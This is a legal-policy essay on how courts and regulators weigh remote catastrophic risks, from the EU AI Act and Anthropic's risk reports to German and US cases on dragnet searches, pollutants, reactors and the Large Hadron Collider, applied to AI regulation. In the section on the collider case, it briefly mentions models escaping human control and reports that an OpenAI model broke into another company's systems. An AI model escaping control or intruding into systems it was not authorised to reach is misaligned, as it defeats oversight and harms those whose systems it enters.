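A lawmaker can also try to avoid balancing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, trace the wording to the EU's rules on medical devices. Those rules define the phrase as requiring only risk reductions that do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI proposal left that definition out.

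The medical-device industry had already tried working without economic considerations. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh cost against safety, and a later European version prohibited this. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict rule encouraged companies to decide when to stop without a principled justification. They prefer the European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, provided that regulators and affected people have a say in what counts as acceptable.

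Someone has to decide when to stop adding safeguards, because each one can cost far more per death prevented than the last. Suppose a danger amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and each new safeguard removes 90% of the remaining danger but costs ten times as much as the one before. The first costs €1 million and prevents 90,000 expected deaths, at about €11 each. The fourth costs €1 billion and prevents 90, at about €11 million each. The fifth costs €10 billion and prevents nine, at more than €1 billion each. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits would probably stop near the fourth, while one required to reduce the danger "as far as possible" would have no reason to stop. The larger the catastrophe, the more safeguards both rules would require, so the strict rule is most defensible where the stakes are highest.

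The final Act keeps part of each approach. It requires the risks of high-risk systems to be reduced through design as far as is technically feasible, a standard that still leaves out cost. It also requires the residual risk to be acceptable, which a provider can hardly judge without some weighing. Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk. Much of the balancing therefore falls to providers, who have an interest in the result.

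### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic calls the balancing step in its Risk Reports the "risk-benefit determination". In the first report, from February 2026, this determination is two sentences long. Anthropic called the risk low for each of its main threats, with a caveat about speeding up the whole field. It concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

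The benefits the report describes include promoting especially useful applications such as those in the life sciences, making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, and informing governments and the public about AI. Anthropic rightly tries to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. It also admits that it will have to rely more on this part of the analysis if the risks rise.

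A court would find several things missing from the determination, including a number for "low". If the possible harm is a billion deaths, a 1 in 100 chance means 10 million expected deaths and a 1 in a million chance means 1,000, and people could call either chance low. The determination also contains no rough estimate of expected damage, though Anthropic says it sometimes makes such estimates when it chooses which threats to study.

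The determination also compares continuing the company's whole activity with stopping it, although most real decisions are about whether to add one more safeguard. Suppose the benefits are worth 100 and the risks 10 on some common scale. An extra safeguard that costs 2 and removes 5 of the risk would be worth having, yet the company passes its test with or without the safeguard.

The same problem affects how the company counts benefits. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives impressive examples, such as an Ebola situation report that now takes the World Health Organization's Africa office less than an hour instead of up to a day. Existing models already provide that benefit, so to justify the risks of a new model, the company would have to show what the new model adds.

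Treating a place at the frontier as the main benefit also creates a reason against almost any expensive safeguard, because it could threaten that place. Anthropic says there is a limit to what it would accept to preserve its position, but it doesn't say what that limit is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how much further the estimate could rise before the benefits no longer justified the risk.

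The company describes the danger differently to investors. In its listing documents, it warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the probability that AI "could kill humans within the next decade" above 10% (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

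These statements are consistent with the February finding of low risk. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Hubinger was talking about AI in general over ten years, while the Risk Report covers particular models at one point in time. But each report can be correct that current models pose little risk while the company helps bring more dangerous ones closer. Anthropic acknowledges that its work may accelerate other developers, by proving that AI is profitable or by letting them learn from its models, and says it isn't obvious whether this increases or reduces risk overall. This effect may be the largest factor to weigh, but it appears only as a caveat.

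### Whether the two sides share a scale

All of these methods assume that someone can compare the two sides. Critics object that rights and interests are often incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that balancing presents moral disagreements as though they were measurements, and so hides the moral argument that should decide them. Grégoire Webber similarly complained that the language of weighing turns political choices into a technical exercise. Timothy Endicott agreed that many of the interests are incommensurable but didn't think this alone should stop judges from deciding such cases.

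Alexy had replied to an earlier version of the objection. He argued that however different an insult and an order to pay damages may be, a judge can compare how much each matters under the constitution, and that a shared point of view and a rough scale are enough for this. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister defended him against Tsakyrakis along similar lines, arguing that balancing means grading how seriously each right is affected, and that judges still have to give moral reasons for each grade. Virgílio Afonso da Silva pointed out that things without a common unit can still be compared, since a person can reasonably accept a small loss of one good for a large gain in another.

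Balancing doesn't need numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative method for the AI Act. An assessor describes the situations in which people might use a system, identifies the rights that each situation promotes or harms, and decides which right has priority in that situation. The resulting rule holds until someone shows a good reason for an exception.

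Da Silva's point removes much of the difficulty of weighing catastrophic risks. If everyone knew that a model would cause a pandemic, nobody would need a common unit to see that preventing it matters more than researchers' convenience. The harder problem is that nobody knows how likely the pandemic is, and a common unit wouldn't help anyone estimate that.

Alexy's reply has a gap when a company does the weighing. Judges and lawyers who disagree about a grade can appeal to the same constitution and to earlier decisions under it. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" does not refer to any such shared text. A biologist who loses access to a model, or an outsider whom the model puts at risk, can say that the company weighed their interests wrongly, but has no agreed standard for showing it.

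## When restrictions justified by remote dangers were challenged

When the state restricts people to prevent a harm that may never happen, judges have to decide how probable the harm must be and what counts as evidence of it. German and American judges have given very different answers, and the same court has sometimes changed its answer.

### The sliding scale and its floor

German police may generally restrict people only to avert a danger, meaning that harm is sufficiently likely. The worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be. A small chance that a gas leak will blow up a house justifies ordering people out of it, but the same chance of a broken window does not. On its own, this sliding scale sets no minimum probability. If a harm is a thousand times worse, a thousandth of the probability is enough, so a large enough catastrophe could justify restrictions even when its probability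 is close to zero.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) set a minimum level of danger needed to justify police data searches. Some of the September 11 attackers had lived in Germany, and police across the country began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. In October 2001 a Düsseldorf court ordered registration offices, universities and the central register of foreigners to hand over data on men of roughly student age and somewhat older. The police received about 5.2 million records and filtered them for current or former students of Muslim faith with ties to certain countries, which left 11,004 men, about 0.2% of the total. Police forces elsewhere ran similar searches, and about 32,000 records ended up in a national database. By 2006 the searches had not identified any sleepers.

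A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the order. The police law required a "present danger", but the lower courts had reasoned that the mere possibility of a terrorist attack was enough because the attack would be so terrible. One court thought it sufficient that particularly serious harm could not be ruled out.

The Constitutional Court disagreed by six votes to two. It kept the sliding scale, but held that the required probability also depends on how severely the measure interferes with people's rights and how likely it is to succeed. A mild measure can therefore be justified by weaker evidence than a harsh one against the same danger. Even for the gravest harms, there must be a sufficient probability, and any serious interference must be based on specific facts.

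The court set a higher minimum for the dragnet search, requiring a "specific danger" (*konkrete Gefahr*). This means that harm must be sufficiently likely in the individual case within the foreseeable future, and the general terrorist threat since 2001 did not meet that standard. The court required this because the search covered millions of people who had given no cause for suspicion, drew on sensitive data such as religion, and could stigmatize Muslims. A legislature may set a lower threshold for less intrusive measures.

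The court did not require damage to be imminent, since a search that took weeks to organize would then nearly always come too late. It also accepted that a danger can be permanent, meaning that harm could occur at any point over a long period. Misuse of a capable AI model would probably be a danger of this kind. But the court still required the state to have facts that made the harm sufficiently probable, not just vague indications or assumptions.

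In her dissent, Justice Haas argued for "reverse proportionality," meaning that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be. Much of her disagreement with the majority was about how heavily the measure burdened people. She saw only a minor interference, because computers compared data that the state mostly already had and quickly discarded nearly all of it. She also argued that a measure doesn't weigh more heavily on one person because it affects others too, whereas the majority counted the number of people affected as part of the burden. The same disagreement would arise over monitoring every customer of an AI company, since each customer may lose little but millions would be affected.

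### From a drifting barge to a revolution

The best-known sliding scale in United States law comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless.

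In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) reasoned that a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose a barge has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking loose and causing $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500, so the owner should pay $100 for an attendant but not $2,000. Hand held that the owner of the barge in the case, the *Anna C*, should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, and the owner had to bear part of the loss. He did not put figures on the formula's terms.

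Three years later Hand used similar reasoning in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). A jury had convicted leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act of conspiring to organize the party and to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Earlier free-speech cases had required a "clear and present danger". Hand took this to mean that a judge should ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies restricting speech as much as is needed to avoid the danger.

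Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness". He argued that if two harms are equally probable, only indifference to future people could explain tolerating the later one. Delay matters only because something may intervene and because forecasts are less reliable further ahead. This argument applies equally to AI. A catastrophe ten years away matters no less because it is later, but a forecast of it deserves less trust.

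Judge Hand's evidence of danger was the Communist Party itself, with its thousands of disciplined members and creed of violent revolution, and the state of the world in 1948, including the Berlin blockade. He gave no numerical probability. Harbor workers see barges break loose and can learn roughly how often it happens, but the United States had no record of Communist revolutions from which to estimate the probability of one.

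The US Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951 by six votes to two. Chief Justice Vinson's opinion for four justices, which FindLaw reproduces, adopted Hand's rule. But Vinson refused to use the chance of a successful revolution as the criterion, because even a doomed attempt would do serious damage. It would still do much less damage than a successful one, so anyone who applies Hand's rule has to pair the probability of each outcome with the harm from that outcome. A regulator who multiplied the deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic by the chance that somebody *tries* to cause one would greatly exaggerate the danger.

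Hand and the Supreme Court also agreed that judges, not the jury, should decide whether the danger was great enough. Hand considered the probability a question of fact, but comparing it with the loss of free speech meant choosing between conflicting interests. A legislature would normally make that choice, but where it couldn't do so in advance for every case, he wanted judges to make it, because a higher court can review their decisions and keep them roughly uniform.

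### Imminence replaces the discount

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally at a farm. Twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross, and the leader said there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. He also announced a march on Congress on July 4. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends, fined him $1,000, and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

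The court struck down the law. It held that a state may punish people for advocating violence only if they aim to incite or produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed, regardless of how serious that action would be. The test protects someone who teaches that a bloody revolution will one day be necessary, but it may not protect someone who urges an angry crowd to smash a shop window now.

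*Brandenburg* overruled *Whitney v. California* but not *Dennis*. In a footnote, the court explained that *Dennis* had upheld the Smith Act on the theory that the Act embodied the principle applied in *Brandenburg*. This is a generous reading of *Dennis*, because Hand had treated immediacy mainly as evidence of probability. Justice Douglas was more direct in his concurrence, writing that the threats in such cases had been "often loud but always puny" and that *Dennis* had distorted the old test beyond recognition.

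A government that had to meet the *Brandenburg* test could almost never restrict an AI model in advance. By the time an attack was imminent, the attacker might already have a copy of the model or its answers. But the test is for advocacy, and part of the reason to wait is that other speakers can still argue back. Argument can't stop a pathogen from spreading, so the case for waiting is weaker when the danger comes from technical help.

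### Why set a minimum at all

Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that when free speech conflicts with security, the Supreme Court requires a minimum probability of harm and disregards any danger below it. Many scholars and lower courts thought these conflicts called for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Masur's reasons for a minimum are that the government has more information than the people it wants to silence, and that judges tend to exaggerate improbable dangers that arouse strong emotions. A minimum corrects for both, because a lawyer who can't show that a disaster is likely enough gains nothing by making it sound worse.

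Good evidence supports the second reason. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) describes how strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. A court that simply trusted such officials' estimates would probably approve too many restrictions.

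Regulators outside the security field use minimums too. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, found them throughout US risk regulation. For example, agencies often use a cutoff of a 1 in 1 million lifetime risk of cancer, and engineers design buildings for an earthquake that happens about once every 475 years. That earthquake still has a 10% chance of happening within 50 years, so "rare" can mean different things in different fields.

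A minimum probability also leads regulators to treat nearly equal dangers very differently. Suppose a regulator ignores any danger with an annual probability below 1 in 100,000. It would count a 1 in 90,000 annual chance of a billion deaths in full, as about 11,000 expected deaths a year, but ignore a 1 in 110,000 chance, which amounts to about 9,000. Small dangers also add up. If a technology created a thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in 110,000 annual chance, the regulator would ignore all of them, even though the chance of at least one happening in a given year would be about 0.9%.

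*Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* defends the American free-speech test on practical grounds: the speech it protects has seldom turned out to be very harmful, so waiting for imminent danger has done little harm. The article argues that this was probably true from 1960 until 2001 but is less certain for the years since, partly because of terrorist recruitment. On this view, requiring imminent danger makes sense where mistakes do little harm. A good record so far offers little reassurance about a catastrophe that could happen only once.

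Masur's point about information may even reverse for AI. A developer usually knows more about its model than the government does, so a strict minimum would favor the better-informed side. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to test the model and hand over the results.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*Brandenburg* left open how courts should treat dangerous technical information. In March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped a small political magazine from publishing journalist Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from unclassified material and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act let the government seek an injunction if a publisher had reason to believe that publishing restricted nuclear data would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

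Judge Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with the article's help. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country develop one faster, and he found that this threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which would make that freedom meaningless.

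This comparison of worst outcomes ignores how likely each one is, so it favors nearly any restriction on information about weapons. A judge following Hand would have had to estimate the probability of each step between the article and the war. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the article helps a country get the bomb sooner, a 1 in 100 chance that this leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened, and that such a war would kill a billion people. The article then causes a million expected deaths, and the injunction looks easy to justify. If each of the two chances is a hundred times smaller, expected deaths fall to 100. Judge Warren had no good way to tell which estimate was closer to the truth, but stating the steps would at least have let the magazine contest them.

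The magazine's strongest argument was that others could find the same information. Reports with similar details turned up on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. That September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

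The injunction restrained one magazine for six months while the same facts remained available elsewhere. A court reviewing a ban on releasing an AI model would also have to ask how much risk the release would add, and the answer could change while the case was pending.

### Lead in gasoline and benzene at work

The judges in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) were reviewing an expert agency and asked for less proof. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Lead was known to be poisonous in high doses, but people also absorbed it from food, paint and water, and nobody had shown how much harm came from car exhaust. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act if emissions "will endanger" public health. Makers of lead additives argued that this required proof of actual harm.

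The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order five to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that someone can be in danger without ever being hurt, and that danger combines probability with severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as a danger. The court would not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect where a law is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontiers of science. The agency could draw conclusions from suggestive studies and incomplete data, as long as it explained its reasoning and didn't rely on hunches.

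Later data supported the agency. Between 1976 and 1980, as lead in gasoline declined, average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37%. If the court had required proof first, people would have kept breathing the lead while scientists gathered the evidence. But Wright indicated that even under a precautionary statute, not every imaginable disaster counts as a danger. In a footnote, he recalled a case in which his court had let an agency give only minimal attention to the possibility of a severe nuclear reactor accident because its probability was so low.

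Four years later, the US Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe and cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. It had little direct evidence about how exposure at or below 10 parts per million affects workers.

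The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left a *significant* risk. He wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors might well be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and most serious disputes will probably fall between them.

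Stevens allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions and did not require anything close to scientific certainty. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the decision put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. In 1987 the agency adopted the same limit again, this time with numerical risk estimates. The demand for better evidence produced a better-supported rule but also left the older, looser limit in force for seven more years.

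Stevens's test also treats uncertainty differently from Hand's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think there is a 60% chance that a model adds a 1 in a million annual risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that it adds a 1 in 1,000 risk. Hand would multiply the average risk, about 1 in 2,500, by the number of deaths, so nearly all of the result would come from the worse possibility. If a court treated 1 in 1,000 as the lowest significant risk, the regulator would fail Stevens's test, because the risk is more likely than not to be lower.

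The outcomes in *Ethyl* and *Benzene* depended heavily on the wording of the two statutes. A legislature that wants regulators to act on incomplete evidence about AI can write a law more like the Clean Air Act, though in Germany it would still have to meet the constitutional minimum.

### A pandemic and unsettled science

In November 2021 the German Constitutional Court reviewed the "federal emergency brake", a COVID-19 law that restricted almost everybody. Parliament had passed it that April, during the third wave. It took effect in any district where the seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. People there had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with some exceptions, and a household could meet only one other person at a time. The restrictions ended once the figure had stayed below 100 for five working days, and the law expired at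 the end of June.

The court upheld the curfew even though experts disagreed about how much it would help. It held that, in general, the state can't simply resolve factual doubts against the people whose rights it seriously restricts. But if a restriction protects interests as weighty as life and health, and the science is not yet conclusive, judges should ask only whether lawmakers made a tenable assessment of the information available at the time. Parliament could reasonably expect a curfew to reduce private gatherings indoors, where the virus spreads easily and the police can hardly check. The court also counted in the law's favor that the restrictions applied only where infections were high and only for a short time.

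The same court had rejected a dragnet search that burdened most people far less than a curfew. The main difference is the evidence of danger. In 2001 the police had no specific facts pointing to an attack in Germany, whereas in 2021 hospitals were treating thousands of patients and health offices were publishing new figures every day. Lawmakers still had to predict how the pandemic would develop and what a curfew would achieve, and the court gave them room to do so, but the danger itself was already observable.

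The emergency brake is also a tiered safeguard with a clear trigger, and it is easier to operate than most AI thresholds. Its restrictions lift automatically when a district's infection rate falls, but a model that others have already copied keeps its capabilities.

### What evidence a capability threshold would need

Suppose a regulator wants to restrict a new model to vetted users. In a trial, people without specialist training attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a biological weapon. They completed 40% of the tasks with the model's help and 20% without it. Nobody knows of a group planning an attack. Experts' estimates of the added annual chance of a mass-casualty attack range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. All of these facts are invented. The American free-speech cases and the two German rulings are not about product regulation, so the table applies their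 reasoning by analogy.

| Rule | What the regulator would have to show | Would this evidence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Dragnet decision, for severe measures against people who gave no cause for suspicion | Specific facts that make harm sufficiently likely | Doubtful: the trial says much about the model but nothing about attackers |
| Hand's rule in *Dennis* | Harm, multiplied by its probability, outweighs the burden | Probably, unless the lowest estimates are right |
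| *Brandenburg* | Intended, imminent and likely lawless action | No |
| *Ethyl* | A reasoned expert judgment under a precautionary law | Probably |
| *Benzene* | A significant risk is more likely than not | Only if most of the evidence points to the higher estimates |
| Pandemic ruling | A tenable assessment of the available information | Perhaps, if a court accepts that the trial shows a real danger |

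Under most of these rules, the regulator's evidence does not connect what a model can do to what someone will do with it. A capability threshold addresses only what the model can do. For evidence of what people will do with it, the regulator could use records of attempted misuse, interviews with people who investigate such attacks, or cases in which would-be attackers failed because they lacked a skill that the model now supplies. For a model that might act dangerously on its own, the regulator would instead need evidence of how it behaves when it has the opportunity. A threshold based on training compute shows neither what a model can do nor how it will behave or be used.

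Developers have acted on less evidence of danger than the German court required in the dragnet case. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, a standard that closely resembles the one the lower courts had applied and the German court rejected. A company may hold itself to that standard, but a state that made "cannot rule out" the legal trigger for monitoring every user would probably lose a court challenge in Germany.

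The state would have a better chance of defending a short delay in one model's release while testers find out more. Police law generally imposes more on the person responsible for a danger than on bystanders, and a developer is closer to the source of the danger than its customers are. A delay of a few weeks also interferes less than permanent monitoring, so under the German scale a lower probability of harm could justify it, as long as the regulator could point to specific facts about that model.

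## When courts were asked to stop or limit a hazardous activity

The Moroccan student in Duisburg and the makers of lead additives sued because they thought the state had restricted too much. Other people have sued for the opposite reason, because they thought a reactor, an experiment or a machine was too dangerous to go ahead as planned. They are in the same position as the passer-by near the unlit post, except that nobody has been hurt yet.

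### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Its fast breeder reactor would turn uranium into plutonium while it ran. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional appeal court doubted that such a vague rule was enough for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the country's highest court.

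In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, partly because its safety rule was stricter than it looked. A safety law can refer to the technical rules that most engineers recognize, which lag behind new technology, or to the state of the art, which is more current. The Act went further by referring to scientific knowledge. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers can't yet provide it, the authority has to refuse the license. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't excuse weak security on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to keep a hostile state from obtaining a model. The court also read the Act as applying the sliding scale, under which the accepted probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows.

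But the court did not require the law to exclude every danger with absolute certainty. It reasoned that such a requirement would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any use of technology, so estimates based on "practical reason" have to suffice. The authority may grant a license only if, by the standards of current science and technology, damage is practically out of the question. The remaining uncertainty is inescapable, and all citizens have to bear it.

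German lawyers call this remainder *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. The term is much narrower than "residual risk" in an AI company's report, which means whatever risk remains after safeguards. If a developer cuts a danger from 10% to 5%, the remaining 5% is residual risk in the company's sense but not in the German one, because a 5% danger is far from out of the question. The developer therefore can't cite Kalkar to argue that everyone must accept that 5%.

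The court set no numerical threshold for "practically out of the question" and left the executive to judge whether a risk met that standard. It also declined to judge the decision to try breeder technology for itself, because it saw no legal criteria for doing so. It added that lawmakers might have to reconsider if new developments undermined their original decision. Germany finished the reactor in the 1980s but never ran it.

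Lawmakers did reconsider nuclear power in general after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight plants that summer and the rest in stages by the end of 2022. A government ethics commission had observed that the risks of nuclear energy were the same as before and only people's perception of them had changed. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten 2012), a legal analysis of the decision, calls it paradoxical that Germany considered the risk too great to accept and yet acceptable for another ten years.

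The German Constitutional Court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) nevertheless found the faster exit largely constitutional. Parliament did not need new findings about the danger, though it owed the power companies compensation for some of their losses. Residual risk therefore limits what a citizen can demand from a court, but a legislature does not have to keep accepting that risk. A parliament could stop a kind of AI development even if no citizen could have forced it to.

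### American courts check the analysis

Opponents of hazardous projects in the United States have mostly relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The act requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before approving it, but lets them approve it whatever the study finds. A judge applying the act has to decide whether the agency studied those effects properly, and has little power to decide whether the risk is too high.

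*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in a permanent repository, would release nothing into the environment. No such repository existed. An appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court reinstated it without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The Commission had also disclosed the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation, which supported its case.

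The judges in *Ethyl* had used almost the same words to defend the limits on lead in gasoline. Under a lenient standard of review, a court checks an agency's judgment only lightly. This helps whichever side the agency is on, which was the side of a restriction in *Ethyl* and of a hazardous industry in *Baltimore Gas*.

Agencies lost when they had not adequately examined a risk. The National Institutes of Health had approved a University of California experiment that would spray engineered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court kept the experiment on hold because the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. But Judge Skelly Wright, who had also written *Ethyl*, lifted a broader order that had stopped the agency from approving other such experiments. In April 1987, researchers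 sprayed bacteria of this kind on strawberries and potatoes in California, without known harm.

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a plan to store used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack, arguing among other things that nobody could calculate the probability of one. The appeals court found the refusal unreasonable because an agency can study how attackers might strike and what damage they would cause without quantifying how likely an attack is. The Commission then did the study and found no significant effect, and the same court accepted that finding in 2011.

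The most useful of these rulings for unlikely catastrophes is *New York v. NRC* (2012). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded that used fuel could stay at power plants for 60 years after their licenses expired and that a permanent repository would be ready when necessary. The appeals court in Washington returned the decision to the Commission for three reasons. The Commission hadn't considered what would happen if the country never built a repository. It had judged future leaks from storage pools by past ones. And it had dismissed fires in the pools as improbable without assessing how bad they would be. The court held that an agency may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must consider both, because risk is probability multiplied by harm.

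For about two years, the Commission issued no final licenses that depended on the old findings. It published a longer study and adopted a new rule, which the court upheld in 2016. All three successful challenges therefore ended with the activity going ahead. The plaintiffs won time and a better analysis, which is useful if the analysis could have changed the decision. Future plaintiffs may find even this harder to win, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how far such studies need to go.

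### A machine that might swallow the Earth

At the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the border between Switzerland and France, physicists smash protons together at nearly the speed of light. CERN, a laboratory that belongs to a group of European states, runs the collider. Before it reached full power, a few critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would consume the Earth. Most physicists replied that such black holes would evaporate at once. Cosmic rays have also always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and certain dense stars could not have survived if such collisions produced dangerous black holes.

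Two of the critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii without a lawyer. They argued that the government, which had helped pay for the machine, first had to study its environmental effects. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that Judge Helen Gillmor treated the worry with respect and wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". But she dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in 2008 because the American contribution was too small to bring the project under the Act, and she suggested that such policy disagreements belonged in politics. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but on the ground that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue in federal court.

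A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the collider, got a fuller answer. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for limiting collisions to energies that older machines had already reached. She claimed that, at worst, the planet would be destroyed in less than five years. The German Constitutional Court (2010) set out the state's duties to people who face such a danger, then rejected her complaint as inadmissible.

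Under the strict standard it stated, current science and technology must practically exclude the possibility of an event of "apocalyptic" proportions. If scientists are seriously discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state has to take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in creating the risk, it has to stop doing so.

The complaint failed because a complainant must show coherently that a danger exists to have such a claim heard. Otherwise officials could not tell relevant warnings from mere prophecies. The woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the ruling. Even the dissenting scientists she relied on claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The court held that the state doesn't have to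 disprove every warning by experiment, because that would make basic research impossible. The government must gather the available knowledge and weigh all tenable views. If it does so responsibly, judges will not settle the scientific dispute themselves.

Someone who brought a similar complaint about AI could probably give a more coherent account of the danger. AI companies describe in their own policies how a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon, and one of OpenAI's models has already broken into another company's systems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how governments should assess such dangers, points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Showing that the German state had breached its duty would be harder, because the state does so only if it has done nothing or its measures are wholly inadequate, and it could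 point to the EU's AI Act.

### Experts with a stake

Johnson, a law professor, wrote his article because no court had ruled on the merits of the collider case, and he thought one should be able to. An American judge can order an activity to stop before trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The end of the world is a large enough hardship to meet the second condition. But the judge can't check the physics, and the experts who can are seldom neutral, because they tend to fear either that stopping the collider would hurt their careers or that running it would kill them.

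The usual tests for scientific testimony don't help much. One is whether anyone can test the theory, but the critics' theory could be confirmed only if the experiment destroyed the planet. Another is whether most scientists in the field accept the theory, but the plaintiffs claim that those scientists have misjudged their own experiment.

Cost-benefit analysis works no better. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had applied it to an earlier accelerator on Long Island. He estimated $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and, over ten years, a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, which he priced at $500 trillion. The expected loss from extinction is therefore $500 million, which leaves the accelerator with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, guesses he considered just as good, and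 got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Economists more often value a life at around $5 million, which puts the loss from six billion deaths at $30 quadrillion and the expected loss at $30 billion.

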